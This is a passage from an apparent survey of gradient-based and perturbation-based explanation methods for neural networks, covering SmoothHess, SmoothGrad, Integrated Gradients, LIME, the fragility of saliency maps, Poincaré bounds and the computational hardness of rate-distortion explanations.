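The first test of SmoothHess was a toy problem, a network trained on two features to output $K x_1 x_2$, with $K$ equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. The Hessian was estimated at $(0,0)$, where the quadrants meet. Except at very small noise widths, SmoothHess gave an interaction of about 2.5, the average of the four values. The softplus version rarely did, whatever the value of $\beta$. The average is a sensible summary, but a single Hessian cannot represent a function that behaves differently in different directions, so 2.5 is not the right value in any quadrant and has the wrong sign where $K$ is −10.

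Torop and colleagues also measured how well different derivatives predict a real network's output. They drew random points within a given distance of a test image, used a Taylor approximation to predict the output at each one, and averaged the squared errors. The results below are for the raw score of the predicted class on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Derivatives used | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
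|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

Combining SmoothGrad with SmoothHess gave the lowest error in all 18 settings, which covered three image datasets, three radii, and both raw scores and an internal neuron. At radius 1 on CIFAR-10, averaging the gradient cut the error tenfold, and adding the Hessian cut it another fourfold. So second derivatives help, but most of the improvement over the plain gradient comes from the averaging. The regions are also small. A distance of 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.018.

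The Hessian helped less in a test of extreme behaviour. Torop and colleagues used each approximation to find the input change of a given length that should lower the predicted probability the most, then counted how many predictions stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 at a length of 0.3, 41% stayed the same with the plain gradient, 27.5% with SmoothGrad, and 26.5% with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together. At a length of 1, SmoothGrad alone flipped every prediction, but 4.5% stayed the same when the Hessian was added. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network is too complex over the larger region for a quadratic to fit.

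The main practical limit is the size of the matrix, which is manageable for images of digits but not for large photographs. One proposal for future work is to estimate only the matrix's leading eigenvectors.

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced, collects second derivatives along a path instead of from a cloud of noise. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input $x$. For two different features $i$ and $j$, the interaction is

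$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta.$$

All the interactions, including those of each feature with itself, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Janizek and colleagues illustrate the advantage of integrating the Hessian along a path with a network whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The output is flat around each of the four possible inputs, so the Hessian is zero at all of them, but the path crosses the region where the features cancel each other. Here too, a ReLU network needs its ReLUs replaced with softplus functions, but it doesn't need retraining.

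The results can be hard to interpret. For $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, the method attributes a quarter of the score to each feature alone, although changing either feature has no effect while the other is at its baseline.

### How curvature makes saliency maps fragile

Curvature also means that two nearly identical pictures can have very different saliency maps. As Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out, a small change $\delta$ to a picture changes the gradient by roughly $H\delta$. They analysed a score with a single non-linear step, $q(w^\top x)$, where each entry of the gradient changes by the proportion

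$$\frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top \delta.$$

If every pixel changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, then $w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For a $w$ of fixed Euclidean norm, this sum can grow with the square root of the number of pixels, so pixel changes that are individually invisible can together make $w^\top \delta$ large.

In this example, however, all entries change by the same proportion, so the map becomes brighter or darker but keeps its pattern. The same is true of any network whose Hessian is nearly a multiple of $gg^\top$. The pattern changes only if the Hessian has other important directions or the picture crosses into linear pieces with different gradients. In a ReLU network with confident predictions, crossing into other pieces is the more likely cause, and it cannot be predicted from the Hessian of the loss at the original picture.

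Ghorbani and colleagues tested how much maps change in practice on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 grey levels, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. (Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in such a photograph would overlap by about 2%.) Deliberately chosen changes of the same size had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. Neither the random nor the deliberate changes altered the label.

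Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could make the map match almost any target. They searched for a picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\|m(x') - m_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\, \|F(x') - F(x)\|^2,$$

where $m$ is the map and $F$ the network's full output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. The search needs second derivatives, so they used softplus functions during it and then tested the finished picture on the original ReLU network. In this way they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, with changes that are barely visible. The attack worked on six explanation methods, with 100 photographs for each, and typically changed the output by only about 0.001.

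They explain this by the curvature of the surface formed by all inputs with the same score. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way while the score stays constant. They proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the length of the walk. For softplus networks, that curvature is at most proportional to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ when computing the map, without retraining, largely restored the original maps. However, the resulting map describes the smoothed network rather than the one that made the prediction.

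Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency maps are wrong. Each map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at its own input, and that sensitivity changes quickly between the two inputs. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it is little help to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, because an invisible change to the scan could make the map highlight a different part.

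### Training networks to curve less

If the problem lies in the network, one remedy is to train it differently. To lower curvature, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the weights small, used softplus functions, and added the size of the Hessian to the training penalty. They estimated that size from random vectors, because computing it exactly would take a backward pass for every pixel. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the brightness range to CIFAR-10 images. The correlation between gradient maps from before and after the noise was added was 0.32 for an ordinary network and 0.73 for one with all three measures. Strong versions of any measure reduced accuracy, but moderate ones did not.

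A small Hessian can be misleading, because halving a score halves its Hessian without making the score any closer to linear. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue by the gradient's length. The inverse of this ratio is roughly the distance at which the gradient might have changed by its own length. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, using smooth functions that closely imitate ReLUs. Ordinary training gave an average ratio of 271, or a distance of about 0.004. Penalising both curvature and gradient length reduced the ratio to 25, or a distance of 0.04, and hardly changed accuracy (77.4% and 77.3%). Random noise changed the gradients of the low-curvature networks about a tenth as much as those of the ordinary networks.

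Srinivas and colleagues also split the Hessian of the loss into two parts. The first, which Singla and colleagues derived, comes from the softmax and depends on the gradients of the raw scores. The second comes from the curvature of the raw scores, which is zero within each linear piece of a true ReLU network. This split may explain why penalising the gradient alone lowered the ratio to 89 and adding the curvature penalty lowered it further.

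In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) penalised the largest eigenvalue of the softmax part of the Hessian during training. On CIFAR-10, this protected attribution maps against deliberate changes to the input about as well as adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered to fool it. They also attacked an ordinary network with changes designed to disrupt its plain gradient map. These changes disrupted Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, more than they disrupted SmoothGrad. Averaging gradients over more inputs does not guarantee a stable explanation, because the choice of inputs also matters.

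## Explanations that average over a neighbourhood

Some methods fall between taking a derivative at one point and searching over a wide set of altered images. They evaluate the model at many inputs and average the results. They differ in which inputs they use and how far those inputs are from the original.

### SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, began with a small experiment. They moved from a photograph towards a copy with faint noise, in steps too small to see. The network labelled every step correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal along the way. They concluded that a local average would mean more than the gradient at any one point, and proposed

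$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \delta_k), \qquad \delta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. *SmoothGrad* chose 10% to 20% of the brightness range, judging by eye, and found little change beyond 50 samples. This neighbourhood is much wider than the network's linear pieces. With $\sigma = 0.15$, a noisy copy of the handwritten digit lies about 4.2 from the original, or 7,000 times the median distance of 0.0006 that Lee and colleagues measured to the nearest border between pieces. Some of the copies are also impossible as images, because noise gives a black pixel a negative brightness half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) put the share of such out-of-range values at up to 12.6% in one experiment, and traced part of the speckle in SmoothGrad maps to them.

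For the ripple function $x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$, whose gradient at $(1, 0)$ is $(1, 10)$, the average slope in $x_2$ is $10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. It falls to 6.1 at $\sigma = 0.001$, to 0.11 at $\sigma = 0.003$, and to almost zero at $\sigma = 0.01$. With unlimited samples, smoothing therefore removes the misleading slope, but with 50 samples the estimate still has a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope in $x_1$.

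Integrated Gradients addresses a different fault. The score $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ and multiply by the distance each feature travels:

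$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image, and the method evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 dimmed copies of the photograph. The baseline determines how far the line extends, and any extra samples lie on the same line. A black pixel gets an attribution of zero even if the network relies on its being black. As Smilkov and colleagues point out, a map multiplied by pixel values in this way can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

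The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only Integrated Gradients meets a list of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove four new uniqueness results to replace the original ones.

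Attributions that add up correctly can still fail to show which features suffice. When two pixels are both fully bright, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel ½ for both the score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Yet either pixel alone guarantees the full score under the first function, while the second requires both.

LIME uses no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut a photograph into patches of similar pixels and grey out random subsets of them. If the mask $s$ has a 1 for every patch that stays, and $z_s$ is the altered photograph, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that solve

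$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{s} e^{-D(x,\, z_s)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z_s) - w^\top s\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le K,$$

where $D$ is a distance and $K$ limits the number of patches in the explanation (10 in their example with photographs). The number of surviving patches is random too, so the samples range from a nearly intact photograph to an almost uniform grey. Here $\sigma$ sets how much the distant samples count. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that no linear fit will be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even among the nearby samples. Some behaviour is also out of reach for patches: if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, the presence or absence of a patch cannot explain it.

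### Fitting a simple function to different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that these three methods and five others, including the plain gradient, all do the same thing. They fit a linear function to the model over some random neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the misfit. SmoothGrad compares slopes:

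$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_\delta\,\big\|\nabla f(x + \delta) - w\big\|^2.$$

The best $w$ is the average of $\nabla f(x + \delta)$, which approaches the plain gradient $\nabla f(x)$ as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients also compares gradients, but over dimmed copies of the picture, while LIME compares outputs.

Whether a method compares slopes or outputs may make no difference. A variant called C-LIME fits a linear function to the model's outputs under the same Gaussian noise as SmoothGrad, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the two converge to the same explanation. This follows from Stein's lemma, which SmoothHess extends to second derivatives. The slope of the least-squares fit is $\mathbb{E}[\delta f(x+\delta)]/\sigma^2$, which by the lemma equals $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\delta)]$. SmoothGrad therefore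 gives the linear predictor of the score with the lowest mean squared error over the noise it averages over. This helps to explain why it predicted scores so much better than the plain gradient in the SmoothHess experiments.

But an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well may fit another badly. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any function in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove that for every explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least $d$. They call this a "no free lunch theorem". By the definition of $d$, every simple function has an error of at least $d$ at some input, so its worst error is at least $d$ on any neighbourhood that contains that input.

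The theorem does not guarantee that anyone would care about this other neighbourhood. It is also weak when the model is close to linear, as the ripple function is. Günther and colleagues make a similar informal conjecture that a model has useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

Han and colleagues also trained a network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 test cases, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the other methods that delete or scale features did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The way a test changes the features defines a neighbourhood, and methods that use the same neighbourhood do better on that test.

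Switching features on and off can also miss a feature's effect. Suppose a score contains the term $\sin(2\pi x_2)$ and $x_2$ is 1. The term is zero there and also when $x_2$ is set to 0, so a method that tries only these two values would find no effect, although the term varies between −1 and 1 for values of $x_2$ in between.

RDE also fits this scheme, though it is not among the eight methods. SmoothGrad and LIME fix a neighbourhood and look for a function that matches the model on it. RDE instead fixes the function to be the constant $f(x)$ and looks for a neighbourhood on which the model matches it.

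### Why a map cannot be both local and complete

The plain gradient describes how the score responds near the input, while Integrated Gradients divides up the whole score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no saliency map can do both in general. They consider piecewise linear models, such as the raw score of a ReLU network, where $f(x) = w_i^\top x + b_i$ on piece $i$, and define two properties:

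- **Weak dependence:** the map is the same for every input in a piece, and depends only on that piece's $w_i$ and $b_i$.
- **Completeness:** some fixed rule recovers the score from the map and the input. Alternatively, the rule may recover the difference between the scores of the input and a baseline, using the maps of both.

The gradient has weak dependence and Integrated Gradients has completeness.

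The proof is a counting argument. With $D$ features, the linear function on a piece has $D$ weights and a bias, which makes $D + 1$ numbers, but the map has only $D$. Two different linear functions must therefore produce the same map. If the map were complete, the rule would return the same score for both functions at every input in the piece. But linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, so the map cannot be complete. Using a baseline on another piece does not help, because the difference in scores depends on $2D + 1$ numbers (two sets of weights and the difference between the biases), and the two maps together have only $2D$.

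The counting argument holds only if the map varies continuously with the weights. Otherwise one could pack $D + 1$ numbers into $D$ by interleaving their digits, though the resulting map would be unreadable. The conflict also disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie on the same piece.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a score that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives:

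| Input | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the score is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. The ranking changes because the attributions depend on the whole line from the baseline to the input, and the part where $x_2$ matters more is a larger share of the line when the line is short.

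Their remedy is to attribute part of the score to the network's biases, using the identity

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b,$$

where $b$ contains all the biases. This has both properties, but it is no longer a map of the picture. For the score $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, it attributes everything to a bias and nothing to the feature.

Weak dependence matters little to someone who wants to know about a wide region, because it concerns a single linear piece and the pieces are often tiny. Completeness does not help much either, because it cannot be used to identify which features suffice, as in the example of the two-pixel score.

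### What smoothing gains and loses

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) study how the width of SmoothGrad's noise, $\sigma$, affects stability and fidelity. Stability means that two networks trained on different samples of the same data produce similar maps, and fidelity means that the smoothed map stays close to the unsmoothed one. They prove an upper bound on the stability error that falls towards zero as $\sigma$ grows, and an upper bound on the fidelity error that rises in proportion to $\sigma$. The measured errors followed the same pattern in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

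For ImageNet, they trained two copies of ResNet-50 on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared the copies' maps in two ways. They scored the maps' similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They also listed the 500 most important pixels in each map and divided the number of pixels on both lists by the number on either.

| Map | Similarity, unsmoothed | Similarity, smoothed | Top-pixel overlap, unsmoothed | Top-pixel overlap, smoothed |
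|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for gradient maps, but from a low base. An overlap of 0.122 means the two networks share only about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Smoothing also reduced the similarity of Integrated Gradients maps between two networks with newer designs, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, from 0.268 to 0.242.

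Ye and Farnia suggest that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know why a particular network made a mistake needs fidelity. A doctor who hopes to learn about a disease from a network trained on scans needs stability, because a pattern that vanishes when someone retrains the network probably doesn't reflect the disease.

Their fidelity measure uses the unsmoothed gradient as the ground truth, which is reasonable only for tiny changes. With wide noise, SmoothGrad lowers the ripple function's slope in $x_2$ from 10 to almost zero. The measure counts this as a large loss of fidelity, even though the smoothed slope predicts the score better for every change in $x_2$ larger than 0.002. Stability in their sense also does not show that any one network's output stays steady when features change.

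### From average squared gradients to expected distortion

There is a direct mathematical link between gradients and that steadiness. If a function's slope is small nearly everywhere, the function cannot vary much. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise for a random number $V$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g(V)\big) \le C\;\mathbb{E}\big[g'(V)^2\big].$$

The constant $C$ depends on the distribution of $V$. It is $\sigma^2$ for Gaussian noise and $L^2/\pi^2$ for a uniform distribution on an interval of length $L$.

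Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, use the inequality to find out which inputs of a slow computer simulation matter. They want to know each input's total Sobol index $S_i$, which is the share of the output's variance that involves input $i$, alone or in combination with others. Estimating it directly takes many runs, but gradients give an upper bound:

$$S_i \le \frac{C_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

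If the bound is below, say, 5%, the input can be ignored. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises the bound by weighting slopes differently across an input's range.

The same reasoning applies to a mask. Keep some pixels of $x$, and draw each of the others independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 to get the altered picture $y$. All the variance in the score now involves at least one replaced pixel, so it is no larger than the sum of the bounds for the individual pixels:

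$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(y)\big) \le \frac{1}{\pi^2} \sum_{i:\, s_i = 0} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Expected distortion has one more ingredient, because it measures changes from the original score rather than from the average one:

$$D(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(y)\big) + \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(y)]\big)^2.$$

Gradients gathered across the region can bound the variance of the network's score, but not how far the average score shifts from the original. For example, a network might give the original digit a score of 0.99 and almost every noisy version a score near zero. The gradients would be tiny across the region and the variance negligible, but the distortion would be about 0.98. Ruling this out also requires running the network on some of the noisy versions and averaging their scores.

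The two-pixel score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ shows what the extra gradients add. At the fully bright input, both slopes are zero, so the gradient there gives no reason to prefer one mask to another. If the mask keeps neither pixel, each slope is 1 for half of the random pictures, and the bound on the variance is $1/\pi^2$, or 0.101. The true variance is 0.056, and adding the squared shift of 0.028 gives a distortion of 1/12. If the mask keeps one pixel, the slope in the other is zero throughout the region, so the bound and the distortion are both zero.

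The inequality requires a continuous score, which ReLU networks have, and no gaps in the values that $V$ can take. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. A function that is 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper has no slope at any value that can occur, but it still varies. The no-gaps condition rules out filling pixels with pure black or pure white at random. The sum over pixels also requires independent replacements, so it does not cover filling a hole with realistic scenery.

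Even when the conditions hold, the bound can be extremely loose. In the ripple function, randomising $x_2$ between 0 and 1 gives an average squared slope of about 50 and a bound of 5.1, but the true variance is 0.00005. Randomising $x_1$ gives a bound of 0.10 and a true variance of 0.083. Choosing the mask with the lower bound would therefore keep $x_2$, the wrong feature. Large squared gradients do not prove that a region is unstable, although small ones can prove that it is stable.

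SmoothGrad would get this case right, because it averages signed slopes and the ripples cancel. Because of the same cancellation, an average slope of zero doesn't guarantee that the output is stable. For example, the score $|x_2 - \tfrac12|$ has an average slope of zero between 0 and 1, but its variance is 1/48.

### Directions instead of pixels

A score can also be flat in a direction that no pixel mask captures. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, give the example $e^{0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2}$. Both features affect it, but it does not change at all along the direction $(-0.3, 0.7)$. To find such directions, they average a matrix built from gradients across the region:

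$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\, \nabla f(x)^\top\big].$$

Each eigenvalue of $C$ is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the active subspace. Fixing the position within that subspace and averaging the score over all other directions gives an approximation whose mean squared error is at most a Poincaré constant times the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

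Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2019) point out in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* that this constant depends on the distribution of the averaged directions once the kept ones are fixed, and that it can be arbitrarily large for distributions with heavier tails, such as the exponential. *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) notes that it can also grow with the number of features. For uniform noise on the 784 pixels of the digit, a general upper bound on the constant is the squared diameter of the region divided by $\pi^2$, or about 79. Pixel masks avoid this growth because their constant stays at $1/\pi^2$.

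Researchers have to estimate the averages from a sample of gradients. *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces* (2018) proves that a modest sample is enough if the function is sufficiently smooth and most eigenvalues are small, but its guarantee depends on a limit on the gradient's size that is usually unknown. Constantine and colleagues warn that samples can miss the important directions if the function changes only in a small part of the region. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 1 within the middle thousandth of a feature's range and is flat elsewhere. Its variance is about ¼, but 1,000 random gradients have a 37% chance of all missing the climb and giving an estimated bound of zero, whereas just ten random outputs would almost certainly include both a 0 and a 1.

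## Choosing features by expected output distortion

Gradients sampled across a region can miss a change in the network's output that computing a few outputs directly would reveal. A more direct way to choose a mask is to run the network on altered images and compare its scores. Fong and Vedaldi did this in 2017 with their deletion and preservation games, and rate-distortion explanations later gave the idea a probabilistic form.

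### From deletion masks to rate-distortion explanations

In the deletion game, a computer looks for the mask $s \in [0,1]^n$ that minimises

$$f(y_s) + \lambda \|1 - s\|_1,$$

where $y_s$ is the altered picture, $\|1-s\|_1$ is the total amount deleted, and $\lambda$ sets the price of deleting more. Fong and Vedaldi deleted regions in three ways: with a constant colour, with random noise and with a heavy blur. They found the mask by gradient descent, usually in 300 steps. The method therefore uses gradients too, but it computes each one at a differently altered picture.

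The search often found masks that confused the network without removing the object. For a photograph of a cup, it produced a mask with intricate swirls along the rim. For another photograph, it put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalised differences between neighbouring cells, and averaged the score over small random shifts of the mask.

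The expected distortion that Macdonald and colleagues introduced in 2019 averages over random fillings, so one lucky filling is not enough for a mask to do well. It also penalises changes in the network's score in either direction, whereas the preservation game rewards any rise. In Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a truck, for example, hiding the rear bumper raised the network's confidence. Expected distortion would count that rise against a mask that discards the bumper.

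Macdonald and colleagues summarise the trade-off between size and accuracy in a rate-distortion function:

$$R(\epsilon) = \min\{\|s\|_0 : s \in \{0,1\}^n,\; D(s) \le \epsilon\}.$$

This is the smallest number of features that keeps the expected distortion $D$ at or below $\epsilon$. The fixed-budget problem in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* expresses the same trade-off by limiting the number of features and minimising $D$.

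For the two-pixel score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, where the gradient and the Hessian are no help, one can work out the whole function by hand. If the mask keeps neither pixel, the score falls short of 1 only when the random sum $u = v_1 + v_2$ is below 1. The probability density of $u$ in that range is $u$ itself, so the expected distortion is

$$\int_0^1 u\,(1-u)^2\,du = \frac{1}{12}.$$

With one pixel kept, the distortion is zero, so $R(\epsilon)$ is 1 for any limit below 1/12 and 0 for any higher limit.

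Selecting either pixel alone gives an equally good mask, so there is no single best one. A reader who sees only the first pixel highlighted might wrongly conclude that the second is irrelevant. An RDE identifies one sufficient set of features, but another equally sufficient set may share no features with it.

### Why the stable set is a subspace

Keeping a feature fixes one coordinate of the input. Fixing 80 of the 784 coordinates leaves a 704-dimensional affine subspace, which is a flat set that passes through the original digit but need not pass through the origin. In three dimensions, fixing the height at one metre leaves a plane parallel to the floor.

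The stable set fills this subspace only if the replacements can take any value, as with Gaussian noise. If they lie between 0 and 1, the stable set is a box within the subspace. For the two-pixel score, the possible inputs form a square, and the two stable sets with one kept pixel are the edges that meet at $(1,1)$. The score is exactly 1 along both edges, but in general it can vary within a stable set even when the average distortion is low.

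This picture also requires the mask to contain only zeros and ones. With an entry of 0.9, the altered pixel is 90% original and 10% replacement. If the replacement is Gaussian noise, that pixel can take any value, although large changes are rare. So if every entry is slightly below 1, the set of possible inputs is the entire space, even if a typical input changes very little.

### Why the best mask is hard to find

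There are more than $10^{110}$ ways to choose 80 pixels out of 784. Even checking one choice exactly can be infeasible, because if each of the other 704 pixels can be black or white, there are almost $10^{212}$ ways to fill them in.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where every feature and the output are 0 or 1, and the features that aren't kept are replaced by fair coin flips. It calls a set of kept features $\delta$-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least $\delta$. The squared change in the output is 1 if the output flips and 0 otherwise, so a set is $\delta$-relevant exactly when its expected distortion is at most $1 - \delta$.

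One of their illustrations is the function "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or not $x_3$". A ReLU network can compute it as $1 - \max(0,\, x_3 - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1))$. At the input $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1, and the distortions are:

| Kept features | Expected distortion |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1/4 |
| $x_3$ | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$, or $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 |

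Keeping $x_3$ alone gives a higher distortion than keeping nothing, because its value of 1 works against the output. Since adding a feature can raise the distortion, a mask with high distortion may contain a smaller one with lower distortion. For example, keeping $x_1$ and $x_3$ gives a distortion of 1/2, while keeping only $x_1$ gives 1/4.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for $½ \le \delta < 1$, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching over sets, and the PP part comes from checking whether a large enough share of the fillings preserve the output for a given set. "Complete" means the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

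The proof starts from a problem already known to be complete, that of deciding whether the first $k$ variables of a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make it true. An explanation can only keep a feature's existing value or randomise it, so Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the $k$ variables two copies, one with the value 0 in the input and one with the value 1. Keeping the first copy amounts to setting the variable to 0, and keeping the second to setting it to 1. If the two copies disagree in a random filling, a coin flip decides the output, so these fillings do not affect which output is in the majority.

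Sampling makes checking a set much easier, though searching over sets remains hard. If we only need to tell sets that preserve the output at least 95% of the time from sets that do so less than 85% of the time, 220 random fillings give the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds. Repeating the test makes errors rarer.

Even finding a set close to the smallest possible size is hard. Keeping all $d$ features gives a set at most $d$ times as large as necessary. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha > 0$, so, roughly speaking, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than keeping every feature.

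The proof reduces from SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Given a formula, it constructs a function that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature in a long extra list is 1. All features start at 1. If some setting satisfies the formula, an explanation only has to keep the features that this setting makes true. The other features are randomised, and because each variable has several copies and counts as true only if all of them are 1, the variables that should be false almost always become false. If no setting satisfies the formula, only the extra list can keep the output at 1, so an explanation has to keep nearly all of the list. The list can be far longer than the formula, so an algorithm that could even roughly distinguish small explanations from large ones would solve SAT.

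ReLU networks of moderate size can compute these functions, so the same difficulty applies to them. Macdonald (2020) states in *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard* that for neural networks it is NP-hard to approximate the rate-distortion function even at a single point. These are worst-case results, and Wäldchen and colleagues point out that people routinely solve many optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every network, but a heuristic may still find good masks for the networks people train.

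### Relaxed masks and random masks

Macdonald and colleagues make the search manageable by allowing mask entries between 0 and 1 and replacing the count of kept features with their sum:

$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^n} \; D(s) + \lambda \|s\|_1.$$

The distortion now changes smoothly enough for gradient descent. Every entry starts at 0.2 and is clipped to stay between 0 and 1.

The starting point can matter. Near the mask that keeps everything, each altered picture is close to the original, and the expected distortion is approximately

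$$D(s) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_i (1-s_i)(v_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\right].$$

Apart from the replacement distribution, this depends only on the input and its gradient, so RDE is itself a local method in this part of the search. It uses information from a wider region only when the mask gives the replacements enough weight.

A sum penalty generally encourages sparse masks, but it does not guarantee them. In the two-pixel example with uniform replacements, a kept fraction $s_i$ ensures that pixel $i$ never drops below $s_i$. The mask $(½, ½)$ therefore holds the score at 1 just as well as $(1, 0)$, and it costs the same. For sums below 1, the distortion is

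$$D(s) = \frac{(1 - s_1 - s_2)^4}{12\,(1-s_1)(1-s_2)},$$

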